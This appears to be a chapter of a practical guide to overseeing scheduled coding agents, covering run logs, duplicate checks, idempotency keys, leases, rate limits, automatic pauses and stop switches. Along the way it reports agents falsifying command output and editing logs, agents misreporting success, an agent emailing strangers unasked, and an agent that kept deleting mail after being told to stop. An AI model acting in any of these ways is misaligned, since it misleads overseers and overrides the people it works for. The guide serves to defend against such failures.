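When agents start other agents, the operator can ask for an "episode", the group of runs that share a recorded origin. The command follows recorded links and does not infer connections from names or timing. By default it examines at most 100 runs from the past seven days. If every run started three others, the total would pass that limit in the fourth round after the first run, reaching 121 runs. The command never labels an episode complete, which is sensible because it can't follow unrecorded links.

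The operator can download an agent's session, a log of its messages and tool calls, to see what it did step by step. GitHub's system can run Claude, Codex, Gemini and other agents as well as its own Copilot, and it converts their logs to one format so that an operator can search them all in the same way. The download command is still experimental, and GitHub says its formats may change.

### What public logs showed about the AI Village emails

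Some operators make their agents' sessions public. In AI Village, an experiment by the non-profit Sage, several AI models use computers and a group chat to pursue a shared goal, and anyone can replay their actions on the project's website. On Christmas Day 2025 the goal was to do random acts of kindness. One agent infuriated Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, by sending him an unsolicited thank-you email.

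The next day Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, traced how the email came to be sent, without access to Sage's internal systems. He couldn't easily find it in the replay page, so he saved the data that the page loaded in the background, which contained what looked like full transcripts. He then had an AI coding tool extract the relevant entries.

The entries showed that the agent had found Pike's address in the public record of a code change. They also included progress notes from three sessions in a row that ended before the agent could send the email. Each note recorded what the agent had typed and that the email had not gone out. The next session continued from there, and the agent sent the email six minutes after the first note. Its list of completed actions showed that it had already written to the creators of two other programming languages.

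The notes worked as a run record should. In each session, the agent could see what it had finished in the previous one, and it did not start over or report sending Pike a second email. The problem was the task and an email account the agent could use without anyone's approval.

The operators had good logs but did not act sooner. In November, Sage had published a post about agents in the same project sending roughly 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors, and most went to addresses the agents had made up. After Willison's article, AI Village co-creator Adam Binksmith wrote that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email, and that it probably should have done so sooner. Somebody has to be responsible for reading the logs and deciding what level of activity is unacceptable.

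### The agent's account and the system's log

The Christmas agent's notes were useful, but an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. Li's agents usually reported success even after creating a duplicate. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that reported deleting confidential information when the underlying data was still accessible.

To check whether something happened, the operator should look at the system where it would have taken place. The project's own list shows whether pull request 418 exists, and the job log shows when the run started. When an agent asks GitHub's system to open a pull request, it immediately gets an identifier, which confirms only that the system has recorded the request. An agent that treats the identifier as proof of success may report a pull request that was never opened.

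The agent's account is more useful for finding out why it did something. The system can log that the agent edited the image loader three times and then stopped, but the reason is probably only in the agent's notes or reasoning. GitHub can include this reason in its reports, labelled as unverified. It separately describes any cause the system worked out from evidence such as exit codes. Many reasons are easy to check. If the agent says it gave up because two tests failed, Dana can run those tests.

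Some reasons for giving up are harder to confirm. If an agent gave up because "the loader's design makes this unfixable", Dana should treat that reason as the agent's opinion.

System logs can be wrong too, especially if the agent can alter them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. At least 96 contained falsified commands or results. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed REAL and then paused. The transcript instead showed SPOOFTEST instantly, because the agent had arranged for a different command to run.

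The falsified entries the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Some agents also edited or deleted log files in their own workspace, but this didn't change the transcripts OpenAI kept elsewhere.

The nightly bug-fixing agent has much less reason to forge anything, but it could still delete a log while tidying up files. The operator can guard against both forgery and deletion by having a separate program write the log where the agent cannot change or delete it.

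### When an AI reads the logs

Nobody can read a thousand long transcripts in a week. Wijk and colleagues had little choice but to have AI summarise theirs, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and they also had about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents under study had improvised. During six days at OpenAI, they used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing, and their analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

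The investigators found the AI agents' analyses "often unreliable". One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to open a malicious pull request with an innocent-looking description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

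Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Greenblatt as describing the AI analysis as "often missing key details", wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Kahn thinks this casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to have AI models monitor the reasoning of other models. Greenblatt's criticism is some evidence against relying on such monitoring, but the investigators were reconstructing several days of activity by hundreds of agents, whereas a monitor may only need to notice one suspicious step.

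The investigators did not measure an error rate, and nearly all the errors they describe came from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Better prompts helped somewhat. The investigators thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI.

An ordinary operator has an easier job. Willison's AI tool had one email to look for, and he could check its timeline against the original entries. Dana could ask an AI to find every attempt on the image loader, then open each record it cites. Asking whether the agents had behaved well this month and accepting the answer would be riskier, because if the AI left out an incident, Dana would have no record of it to check. Questions such as how many runs started at 02:00 don't need an AI if the run records have fields for details like start time.

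### Marking an agent's work

A maintainer usually has no access to the operator's run records and has to recognise agent work from marks on the submission. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues catalogued these marks in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) and, on 20 October 2025, counted how often each appeared on GitHub. A search for the co-author address used by Claude Code returned about 2.7 million results. A search for branch names beginning with "codex/", which OpenAI's Codex uses, returned about 2.1 million. Other agents leave labels or configuration files.

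A configuration file is weaker evidence than a co-author line because it shows that somebody once set up an agent in the repository, but not which changes the agent wrote. These marks also differ between products and change quickly, so Robbes and colleagues started a shared list that other researchers can update.

Users can remove some marks through ordinary settings. Google lets Jules users choose who appears as the author of a commit. The default is Jules alone, but users can have both names appear or select "User only", which shows only their own. The choice applies to all of that user's repositories and tasks, including scheduled ones.

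"User only" removes Jules's name from the commit, which seems to have been the more common sign of its work. In the October 2025 counts, about 10,100 results named Jules as a commit's author or co-author, and about 1,500 had branch names beginning with "jules/". A maintainer might still recognise the branch name or the writing style, but the author line would look like a person's.

Google introduced the choices because users' GitHub profiles didn't reflect work they had started. Naming the user can also help maintainers, because it identifies somebody who can answer questions and turn off the timer. But a maintainer who sees only a person's name may reply as if that person had written the code. Many projects also require contributors to disclose AI use, and under "User only" the user has to remember to do so. For a scheduled agent, the setting that shows both names seems better.

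A good label names the operator and the agent, and links to the run. Naming the model isn't enough. The email to Pike carried the name "Claude Opus 4.5" and mentioned AI Village less prominently. Willison saw comments from people who were angry with Anthropic, which makes Claude but had no part in running the experiment.

GitHub Agentic Workflows adds a visible footer that links to the run, along with hidden text that identifies the workflow. GitHub's *Footer Control* explains that the hidden text stays even if an operator turns off the footer. A single search for that text can find everything the workflow has posted in a repository, which would save a lot of time after a flood. GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference* also lists an option for operators to set their own tracker identifier.

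These marks are good for finding an agent's work but weaker as proof of where it came from. Anyone can copy hidden text into a pull request, so a careful searcher also checks which account posted it. A custom program that posts to GitHub directly won't add the marks unless its author includes them. Outside maintainers can't open the footer's link if the run took place in a private repository.

### Log volume and privacy

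Run records are small enough to keep for years. If each record takes two kilobytes and the nightly agent handles ten bugs a night, a year of records takes about 7.3 megabytes. Keeping every transcript forever could produce more than operators can store or read, so they could delete routine transcripts after a few weeks. GitHub's log command similarly downloads a compact set of usage data by default and tries to keep its store below one gigabyte.

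Deleting transcripts can destroy the evidence of a fault before an operator discovers it. It makes sense to keep transcripts longer for runs where the agent failed, gave up or drew a complaint, and to suspend all deletion during an incident.

People may also stop reading reports if there are too many. GitHub's system records runs that took no action in a single tracking issue instead of opening a new issue for each one. The status table could similarly hide "nothing to do" rows until somebody asks for them.

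Privacy is the harder objection, because a transcript can contain passwords, customers' data, private code and whatever a user typed into the prompt. GitHub leaves raw logs out of its failure reports because they may contain secrets. It removes recognised secrets from the agent's stated reason before including it, and leaves the reason out of run summaries if the removal fails. As a result, some reports lack the detail needed to explain an unusual failure, and the operator has to open the full logs.

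An agent's operator can publish part of its record and keep the rest private. A receiving project needs to know which agent made a submission, who runs it, and whether it has stopped working on the bug, but rarely needs the transcript. AI Village published nearly everything. Its emails warned recipients about this, but Pike received the warning only after his address was in the logs. Willison removed the address before quoting the logs.

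Even a short public status entry can expose a security flaw. If the bug-fixing agent finds a way to log in without a password and fails to fix it, the entry "Login bypass: gave up" would show attackers where to look. The operator should keep that entry private and report the bug through the project's security contact.

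## Limits, duplicate checks and automatic pauses

A status table helps only when somebody looks at it, so an operator also needs controls that act without a person, especially overnight. Some take one line of configuration but stop only crude floods. Detecting a reworded copy of an earlier fix takes more work.

### The agent asks and a separate program submits

The easiest control to add is an instruction such as "open at most three pull requests and never repeat one". Models usually follow such instructions, but an agent that holds a GitHub key can still open a fourth pull request if it miscounts. It is safer to take away the key and have the agent send a description of each proposed submission to a separate program, the submitter, which checks the request and carries it out with its own key.

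GitHub Agentic Workflows uses this arrangement and calls the permitted requests "safe outputs". GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* sets out the steps for a code change:

1. The agent commits its fix to a temporary copy of the repository and requests a pull request.
2. The system exports the commits as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.
3. The submitter fetches the latest version of the project and applies the patch to a new branch.
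4. The submitter pushes the branch and opens the pull request.

By default, the submitter rejects a patch that touches more than 100 files or is larger than one megabyte. It also rejects changes to sensitive files, such as the list of outside code a project depends on and anything in the `.github` folder. That folder holds the agents' own settings, so an agent can't raise its cap by proposing a change there. New pull requests open as drafts unless the operator chooses otherwise, and the agent can't override that choice.

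The submitter is a good place for other checks too, because it receives the requests from all of an agent's runs. Operators who don't use GitHub's system can write their own submitter, which needs a key, a queue of requests and a counter.

This arrangement fails if the agent can find another key. For example, if Dana's personal GitHub key is in a file on the same machine, the agent can use it to open pull requests that bypass every limit. The separation also doesn't guarantee that a person reads the work, because an experimental GitHub option lets the submitter merge pull requests automatically once they pass policy checks.

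### Caps, delays, time limits and expiry

GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes several limits that work alongside the submitter. None of them is enough alone:

| Control | Default | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per run | One new pull request and one new issue | One more of each from every extra run |
| Time limit | 20 minutes for the agent's own step | Any number of short runs |
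| Fixed delays | 10 seconds between assigning tasks to agents, 5 seconds between starting other workflows | Up to 360 assignments an hour, if the operator raises the cap |
| Concurrency group | One run at a time for a scheduled agent | The same work again in the next run |
| Stop date | None until the operator sets one | Runs already under way |
| Expiry | None until the operator sets one | A new copy after the old one closes |

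In the earlier example, the nightly agent opened 15 pull requests for the same three bugs over five nights. A cap of one pull request per run would cut the total to five. But if the agent always starts with the worst bug, all five would fix that bug, so 80% would still be duplicates and the maintainer would never hear about the other two bugs.

Caps are more useful against agents that start other agents. GitHub's default cap of one keeps *m*, the average number of further runs that each run starts, from rising above 1. If *m* is exactly 1, a chain never branches but may never end. A separate GitHub rule usually ends it, because issues and comments posted from GitHub's standard bot account do not trigger other workflows. An operator who has the submitter post from a different account may lose that protection.

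GitHub's documentation gives two defaults for the cap on starting other workflows: one in *Rate Limiting Controls* and three in the list of safe outputs. A cap of three would let *m* rise well above 1, so operators should set the number themselves.

A concurrency group is a label shared by runs that must take turns. According to GitHub's *Concurrency Control*, all runs of one scheduled agent share a group, and by default only one agent job runs at a time for each AI product. Taking turns makes a queue check effective, though it doesn't prevent duplicates on its own. If a faulty timer starts the agent 12 times, the later runs begin after the first has finished, so the check can find the first run's pull requests.

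Operators can also set a date after which an agent starts no new runs, which is useful for trials that people might forget about. A calendar date is clearer than a relative limit such as "+48h", because GitHub's *Ephemerals* says the relative limit starts when the operator compiles the agent's instructions into a job, while *Rate Limiting Controls* says it starts at the trigger.

Expiry closes an agent's issue or pull request after a set number of days. For pull requests, it works only within the operator's own repository, so it won't close those opened by a stranger's agent. A person can keep an item open by unticking a box in its description.

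Letting pull requests expire can create duplicates. If the agent checks only open pull requests and they expire after 14 days, it will resubmit each unmerged fix every two weeks. If it treats every closed pull request as rejected, it will never resubmit a fix that nobody had time to read. The run record should therefore store "expired" and "rejected" as different outcomes.

GitHub can also close up to ten older issues from the same agent whenever the agent opens a new one. This works well for a weekly report, where only the latest copy matters. It would be a bad setting for a bug-finding agent, because Tuesday's issue about a page count would close Monday's unfixed issue about the blank date. The equivalent option for comments hides older ones. GitHub describes an agent that drafts documentation for Microsoft's Aspire project, where a companion job hides its old status comments on each new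 run.

### Recognising a duplicate

The weakest useful check compares titles. GitHub offers one for issues, off by default, that compares a new title with those of other issues from the same run, open issues and recently closed ones. The operator can require an exact match or allow titles to differ by up to a set number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions (the edit distance). If the software submitting an issue drops it as a duplicate, it records which title matched and how closely.

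No edit-distance limit works well for titles that a model writes from scratch each night. "Fix crash on blank date" and "Fix crash on empty date" describe the same bug and are five edits apart, while "Fix crash on save" and "Fix crash on load" describe different bugs and are only four apart. A limit of five catches the duplicate but also rejects a new bug report. It would still miss "Handle missing dates", another title for the blank-date bug.

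Titles are more reliable if a program generates them. Renovate, a bot that proposes updates to the outside code a project uses, treats the branch name and title together as a key. If somebody closed a pull request with that key, Renovate doesn't propose the update again. The nightly agent has no such record of rejected work.

Renovate's documentation also shows how such a key can be too broad or too narrow. In one example, Renovate treats version 4 of the lodash library as unwanted and then ignores every later release of version 4 as well. The documentation also warns about "immortal" pull requests, which come back each time someone closes them because Renovate has no good way to record the refusal.

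A better check looks for another pull request that cites the same issue number, which catches duplicates with reworded titles. It doesn't help if the agent found the bug itself and no issue exists. It can also block legitimate work when one issue needs several pull requests.

The submitter can also compare the code. Two patches that change the same lines of the same function probably fix the same bug, although a function can have two bugs. Comparing whole patches gives fewer false matches. Cursor's *Bugbot* describes this kind of check for reviews. Bugbot stores a patch ID, a short string that Git computes from the changes, and skips the review if it has already reviewed a patch with the same ID. Comparing patch IDs would catch a run that sent the same fix twice, but it would miss most of the nightly duplicates because the model writes slightly different code each time.

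### An idempotency key for each bug

A key avoids these comparisons if it identifies the intended action rather than the text the model produced. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds one by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time into a short code that is always the same for the same inputs. This key suits a retry a few seconds later, but it wouldn't match a fix made on Monday with a copy made on Tuesday, because both the date and the wording would have changed.

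The nightly agent needs a key built from the project, the bug and the version of the affected code:

```
bug = file + function + type of error    # from the test output, not the title
key = hash(project, bug, current text of the function)

if a maintainer rejected a fix for (project, bug):   stop, "rejected"
if a fix for (project, bug) is open:                 stop, "already open"
if claim(key, 30 minutes) fails:                     stop, "taken or finished"

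write and test the fix
if there is no acceptable fix:      save the key as "gave up", stop
if the claim has expired:           stop, "claim lost"

submit from a branch named after the key
if no reply comes:                  look for that branch, then retry with the same name
save the key with the pull request's number
when the pull request closes:       save "merged", "rejected" or "expired"
```

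The lookup of rejected work deliberately leaves out the code version. For example, if a maintainer has said that the program is supposed to refuse blank dates, rewriting the function doesn't change that decision.

The version does matter for other outcomes. If the agent gave up on the image loader, the key stays the same until somebody edits the loader, after which the agent may try again. If a merged fix solved the crash but a later rewrite brought it back, the new code gives a new key. The key uses the text of the function because a project-wide version number would change with every commit, making the bug look new every night.

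If somebody reverts a merged fix exactly, the old text returns and the old key blocks another attempt. The block is probably right, since the person may have had a reason for the revert, but the owner needs a way to release the key.

The bug's label is the weakest part of the duplicate check. For a crash, a program can read the file, function and error type from the test output. A price that rounds the wrong way may produce no error, so the model has to describe the bug. If it describes the same bug differently the next time, the key changes and the check misses the duplicate. Two bugs in one function can also get the same label, in which case the check suppresses one of them.

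Li's simulations suggest that keys are worth using. When every simulated service accepted keys, agents attached one in 98% of attempts, and the share of attempts that produced a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In 432 cases an agent resent a delayed request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. Duplicates occurred when the first attempt had no key or the agent changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". It is therefore better for the submitter, not the model, to create the key.

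If a service doesn't accept keys, the submitter can wait before checking and resending. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours and the submitter waited up to an hour, every action happened exactly once in 84% of Li's attempts. When a program attached keys, that rose to 94%, in a fraction of the time. A nightly agent has time to wait an hour, so waiting is a reasonable second choice.

GitHub refuses a second open pull request from the same branch, so a branch name can serve as the key. By default, Agentic Workflows adds a random ending to each branch name, which prevents this. Operators can turn that off so that an existing branch blocks a new pull request. They should also turn off the fallback that opens an issue when a pull request fails, or each blocked duplicate may become a duplicate issue. Deleting a branch frees its name, so the submitter still needs its own record of rejected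 fixes.

### Leases for agents that work in parallel

A key can stop two copies of an agent from submitting the same fix, but both may already have spent twenty minutes writing it. A lease makes the second copy choose a different task before it starts work.

A lease can be as simple as a text file. Anthropic describes parallel Claude agents that claim a task by writing a file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder in a shared repository. The file doesn't expire by itself, so if the agent crashes, something else has to remove it.

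Agents can be bad at managing locks. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an experiment at Cursor in which agents coordinated through one shared file. Some held the lock for too long or never released it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor later had planning agents create tasks for worker agents, which didn't need to coordinate with one another, and this solved most of the problems.

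The program around the model should therefore take, renew and release the lease. A lease that is too short lets a second copy start while the first is still working, but a long one delays recovery after a crash. For an agent with a 20-minute limit, 30 minutes seems reasonable. Before opening the pull request, the submitter should also check that the lease is still valid, in case a slow run finishes after another has taken over.

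Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measured how much leases help. Sarkar built grite, a tool that keeps a shared task list inside a project's Git repository, and simulated up to 32 agents choosing from the same pool of tasks. The results for 32 agents were:

| Arrangement | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Different tasks finished per round | Conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|---|
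| No coordination | 78% | 2.33 | 410 |
| Leases only | 64% | 3.84 | 138 |
| Leases and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.00 | 48 |

Leases alone didn't prevent most of the duplicate work, because a lease ends when its task does. The next agent finds no lease and does the task again. GitHub's concurrency groups have the same weakness, since they stop runs from overlapping but don't give the later run a record of what the earlier one did.

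The 0% is limited evidence about real agents, because the simulated agents were simple scripts that always followed the rules and every task had a fixed identity. Scripts that skip finished tasks will naturally repeat very few of them. A real agent first has to recognise that two descriptions refer to the same bug, and it can ignore grite's leases, which are only advisory. Sarkar expects the numbers to differ for real agents. The comparison between the arrangements is more useful, because it shows why an operator who adds leases also needs a record of finished work.

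*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes leases in use at MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. Its five agents plan changes, write them, review them, release them for testing and reconcile the records afterwards. The agents don't send each other messages. Each one looks on GitHub for an item that meets a particular condition, takes a lease on that item and phase, and works out the state of the task from GitHub instead of relying on memory. Before acting, it checks whether an earlier run has already done the work. It saves the result under a key made from the item, the phase and the exact code version.

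The exact version matters because code can change after somebody approves it. In one case, a new commit arrived after approval and testing, and the reviewing agent stopped rather than reuse test results from the earlier version.

Pang and colleagues audited 50 records on 26 issues and pull requests, created over about three days in July 2026. Five pull requests reached the stage where the system ties a test release to one exact version. Three of them went on to a test release and two stopped, which shows that the system can both advance and halt work. The researchers did not measure how often it produced duplicates or test whether it recovered from deliberate interruptions. They all work for MewDesign.

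They also acknowledge a gap in their leases: two agents can both read that an item is free before either has written its claim. Operators can close this gap by keeping claims in a database that checks whether a key already has an entry and adds or refuses the new one in a single step.

### Pausing when a number looks wrong

Caps and keys deal with faults that the operator has thought of. An automatic pause responds to a measurement, whatever caused it. When the number passes a limit, the submitter refuses further requests and the scheduler starts no more runs until a person restarts the agent. These four measurements cover different kinds of trouble:

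| Measurement | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions per day | A faulty timer or a chain of agents | Three duplicates every night |
| Open submissions that nobody has reviewed | A pile-up while the maintainer is away | Duplicates that the maintainer closes promptly |
| Share closed without merging | Work the project doesn't want | A flood that nobody has answered yet |
| Repeated failures | An agent stuck on one bug | Failures spread over many bugs |

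#### Submissions per day

A daily limit should be high enough that ordinary days rarely reach it. Suppose the agent averages two submissions a day and they arrive independently. The daily number then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* submissions is e⁻²2ᵏ/*k*!. The chance of seven or more is

1 − e⁻²(1 + 2 + 2²/2! + … + 2⁶/6!) ≈ 0.0045,

or about one day in 220. Other limits give very different rates of false alarm:

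| Pause on this submission of the day | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|
| Fifth | 19 days |
| Sixth | 60 days |
| Seventh | 220 days |
| Eighth | 2.5 years |
| Tenth | 59 years |

A threshold of seven looks like a good choice. It would cause a false alarm less than twice a year, which is tolerable, and let a runaway agent submit only six pull requests before the pause. A threshold of ten would almost never cause a false alarm, but it would let nine pull requests through.

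With the limit at seven, an operator with 50 such agents would get a false alarm every four or five days, and might start restarting agents without checking them first. Real submissions also come in clusters, for example when one careless change breaks eight functions, so false alarms will be more common than the formula predicts. Counting how often the limit would have tripped in the past few months gives a better estimate.

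A limit of seven is too high to affect the agent that submits three duplicates every night.

#### Open submissions that nobody has reviewed

A limit on open submissions stops the slower pile-up. GitHub lets an operator attach a search to an agent's trigger and skip the run if the search finds a set number of items. A search for the agent's own open pull requests, with a limit of three, would stop the nightly agent from starting on Tuesday. The agent starts again by itself as soon as somebody closes one of the three, so this isn't quite an automatic pause.

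The search covers only the repository where the agent's job runs, so it won't find work the agent submits to other people's projects.

Separate limits for each project can do little to limit an agent's total output. An agent limited to six pull requests a day on each of 40 projects could send 240 a day without exceeding any limit. This needn't be deliberate, since an agent with a list of projects may move to the next one when it reaches a limit. The submitter should also count everything the operator's agents send across all projects.

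#### Share closed without merging

A limit on rejected work needs to account for how much rejection is normal. In the data for *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, maintainers merged 71% of agent pull requests overall but only 64% of bug fixes. Suppose each of an agent's fixes independently has a 36% chance of closing unmerged. A rule that pauses the agent when at least five of ten fixes close unmerged would trip in 27% of batches, even if the agent's underlying rejection rate hadn't changed. Raising the threshold to eight of ten would reduce that to about 0.6%.

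The right threshold depends on the agent. Maintainers merged 42% of the bug fixes from GitHub's Copilot, and at that rate the eight-of-ten rule would trip in about 14% of batches. These merge rates come from 2025 and count some still-open work as unmerged, so once an agent has its own history, that is a better guide.

#### Repeated failures

Tools that repair code automatically already commonly pause after repeated failures. By default, VGV Bot stops after three consecutive failed attempts and leaves the pull request for a person, according to its *Auto-Fix CI Failures* page. The count restarts when a person pushes a new commit. Bernstein, a program that runs coding agents, adds a "needs-human" label when an agent reaches its limit, and won't start an attempt that would exceed a spending cap.

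Autofix can make at most three fixes per pull request in 24 hours, but this cap doesn't apply when Autofix creates a new branch or pull request. Cursor's documentation recommends the new-branch setting. The cap also applies to each pull request separately, so 30 open pull requests could receive 90 automatic fixes in a day.

Some agent programs have no limit of this kind. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 confirmed cases of loops without a firm limit, found in 47 of the 6,549 agent projects searched. In one, a planner kept calling a model until it returned a plan in the right format, with no limit on attempts, time or cost. Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed case, but the search could find only the patterns its designers had included.

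*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests catching loops inside a run with a hard limit on steps, such as 50, and a check for repeated calls to the same tool with the same inputs. The repeat check can miss an agent that rewords its search each time, and it can wrongly flag one that reruns the same tests after every edit. Counting repeated test failures without a code change in between would avoid that false alarm.

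### The nightly agent with these controls

Dana caps the agent at three pull requests per run, gives each bug a key and adds a pause on the seventh submission of the day. On Monday night the agent finds three bugs and opens three pull requests, which nobody reviews. On each of the next four nights it finds the same bugs, but the submitter has a record of an open fix for each one. The submitter blocks all 12 repeat requests, so the project receives three pull requests instead of 15.

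If the agent finds a fourth bug on Wednesday, that fix goes through. The record stops the agent from resubmitting the blank-date fix on Friday if a maintainer rejects it on Thursday.

The table compares the number of pull requests under different controls. The last column assumes that a faulty timer starts 12 runs at once and every run finds the same three bugs.

| Control | Five nights with no reviews | Twelve runs at once |
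|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 36 |
| Cap of one per run | 5 | 12 |
| Runs take turns | 15 | 36 |
| Check for open fixes | 3 | Up to 36 |
| Runs take turns and check for open fixes | 3 | 3 |
| Pause on the seventh submission of the day | 15 | 6 |
| Key that only one run can claim | 3 | 3 |

Taking turns and checking for open fixes works as well as a key in both cases and is much easier to set up. The key is more useful when copies of the agent need to work in parallel, when a reply goes missing, or when a maintainer has closed the earlier fix.

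### What tight limits cost

A limit blocks good work along with bad. Suppose the agent finds three new bugs every night from Monday to Friday, and the maintainer reviews pull requests only at the weekend. With a limit of three open pull requests, the maintainer gets three fixes a week instead of 15. If 64% of the fixes are worth merging, the project loses nearly eight useful ones a week.

Whether the limit causes that loss depends on how much time the maintainer has. At 15 minutes each, 15 reviews take almost four hours, so a maintainer with four hours to spare would lose those fixes because of the limit. One with 45 minutes would have reviewed only three anyway, and loses only the choice of which three. That choice can matter, because a fix for a data-loss bug might be waiting behind three spelling corrections. The submitter could sort waiting requests by severity or reserve one place for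 urgent fixes.

Old pull requests can also use up a limit. Renovate caps the number it keeps open, so updates that nobody merges can hold back new ones. An add-on listed by Ecosyste.ms periodically closes stale pull requests to make room. The nightly agent would likewise have less room for new fixes if two of its three places were taken by fixes the maintainer couldn't decide on.

After Autofix stopped, the Cursor user with 20 bugs lost time because they had to start another agent by hand to continue. More work is lost when nobody notices a pause. If the nightly agent averages two submissions a day, a pause triggered by chance loses one day's work if Dana restarts the agent the next morning, but about 28 submissions if Dana is away for two weeks. The pause should therefore alert someone who can restart the agent.

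GitHub advises operators to start with low limits and raise them as needed. This suits an agent that finds bugs, because a bug it doesn't report tonight will usually still be there tomorrow. A maintainer who gets 36 pull requests overnight may also block the agent permanently.

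## Building a switch that stops the agent

Limits reduce how much an agent can send, but sooner or later somebody may need it to send nothing at all. Suppose Dana wakes at three in the morning to a complaint about the nightly agent, opens its job on GitHub and cancels the run. Another pull request could still come from:

- a second run that was waiting for the first to finish
- the timer, which will start a new run the next night
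- a review agent that the cancelled run set off, and any agents it starts in turn
- a request that timed out, which a software library is about to send again
- a request already waiting in the submitter's queue
- a leftover program on another machine that still has a working key

An agent is off when no program acting for it can write to any project, and none can regain that ability until a person restores it.

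### Six places to stop an agent

The options below run roughly from the narrowest reach to the widest.

| Where to stop it | Speed | What it misses | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | Seconds to minutes, if the agent complies | Every other run, and this one if the agent doesn't comply | Nothing |
| The run | Usually seconds | Queued runs, the schedule and child agents | Work in progress |
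| The trigger | Immediate for new runs | Runs already started or queued, and other triggers | Any useful work the trigger starts |
| The credential | Immediate to several hours | Other keys, and the cost of a program that keeps running | Everything else that uses the key |
| The account | Immediate if the operator's organisation manages it, otherwise up to the platform | Other accounts and services | Everything people do from that account |
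| The network or computer | Seconds, if somebody can reach it | Copies elsewhere and requests already sent | Everything else on that network or machine, possibly including the logs |

An agent that obeys a stop message can still take a while to stop. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains that Copilot acts on a new instruction after it finishes its current tool call. If that call runs a 15-minute test suite, an instruction to stop could wait nearly 15 minutes.

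Cancelling a run doesn't depend on the agent, and often the person who notices the problem can do it. The business software company ServiceNow recommends trying this first, partly because it doesn't require an administrator. But if a faulty timer has started 12 runs, someone has to cancel each one.

An agent can have several triggers. Anthropic's Claude Code can start a scheduled task on a timer, after an event on GitHub, or when another program calls the task's web address with a token. Removing the timer leaves the other two triggers in place.

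Cutting off an agent's access may not stop it at once. Okta, which sells login systems, offers what it calls a kill switch for AI agents. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. According to Okta, the agent then can't get new tokens, but tokens it already has keep working until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. If tokens last an hour, an agent that got one at 2:59 and was disabled at 3:00 could keep writing until 3:59.

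An operator can also restore access by accident. Claude Code's scheduled tasks use the operator's own GitHub connection. According to Anthropic, if that connection is missing, a task skips its runs for up to 72 hours and resumes by itself if the operator reconnects within that time. If Dana disconnected GitHub on Monday to stop the agent and reconnected on Tuesday for other work, the agent would run again on Tuesday night.

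Suspending the account is clumsy for the same reason. These tasks open pull requests under the operator's name, so a suspension would also lock Dana out. Giving each agent its own account and key avoids this.

MintMCP sells a gateway that sits between agents and their tools. One switch disables the gateway for a whole organisation, and according to MintMCP, open sessions fail on their next request. The switch also cuts employees off from the tools they use through the gateway. It would not stop an agent that contacts GitHub directly.

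Turning off the computer stops an agent that runs on only one. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that large AI systems run across many machines, so there is no single computer to turn off.

It is best to combine several of these stops in one command, and the order matters. If Dana cancels the current run first, the scheduler may start a queued run in its place. This order avoids that:

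```
stop(agent):
    set the agent's switch to "off"          # the submitter refuses new writes
    disable every trigger                    # timer, GitHub events, outside calls
    cancel queued runs, then running ones    # and any runs they started
    revoke the agent's tokens
    save the logs
    list every request with no known result
```

The switch acts on the submitter first because all the agent's writes should pass through it. Refusing writes there blocks the current run, its retries and any child agents that use the same submitter. Revoking the tokens comes later because replacing them takes work, but it should come first if somebody may have stolen a key.

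The submitter should check the switch before every write and refuse to write if it can't read the setting. TechTarget recommends the same principle for agents that lose contact with their control system. A fault in the switch will also stop a healthy agent, but a bug-finding agent can miss a night without much harm.

### Why the switch must sit outside the agent

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent had kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. She had asked it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

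Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the program shortens a long conversation to fit what the model can read. In posts Willison quotes, Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. In her screenshot, she asks the agent at 6:00 what it is doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she tells it to stop. It kept running commands to delete mail.

Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. In a later message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

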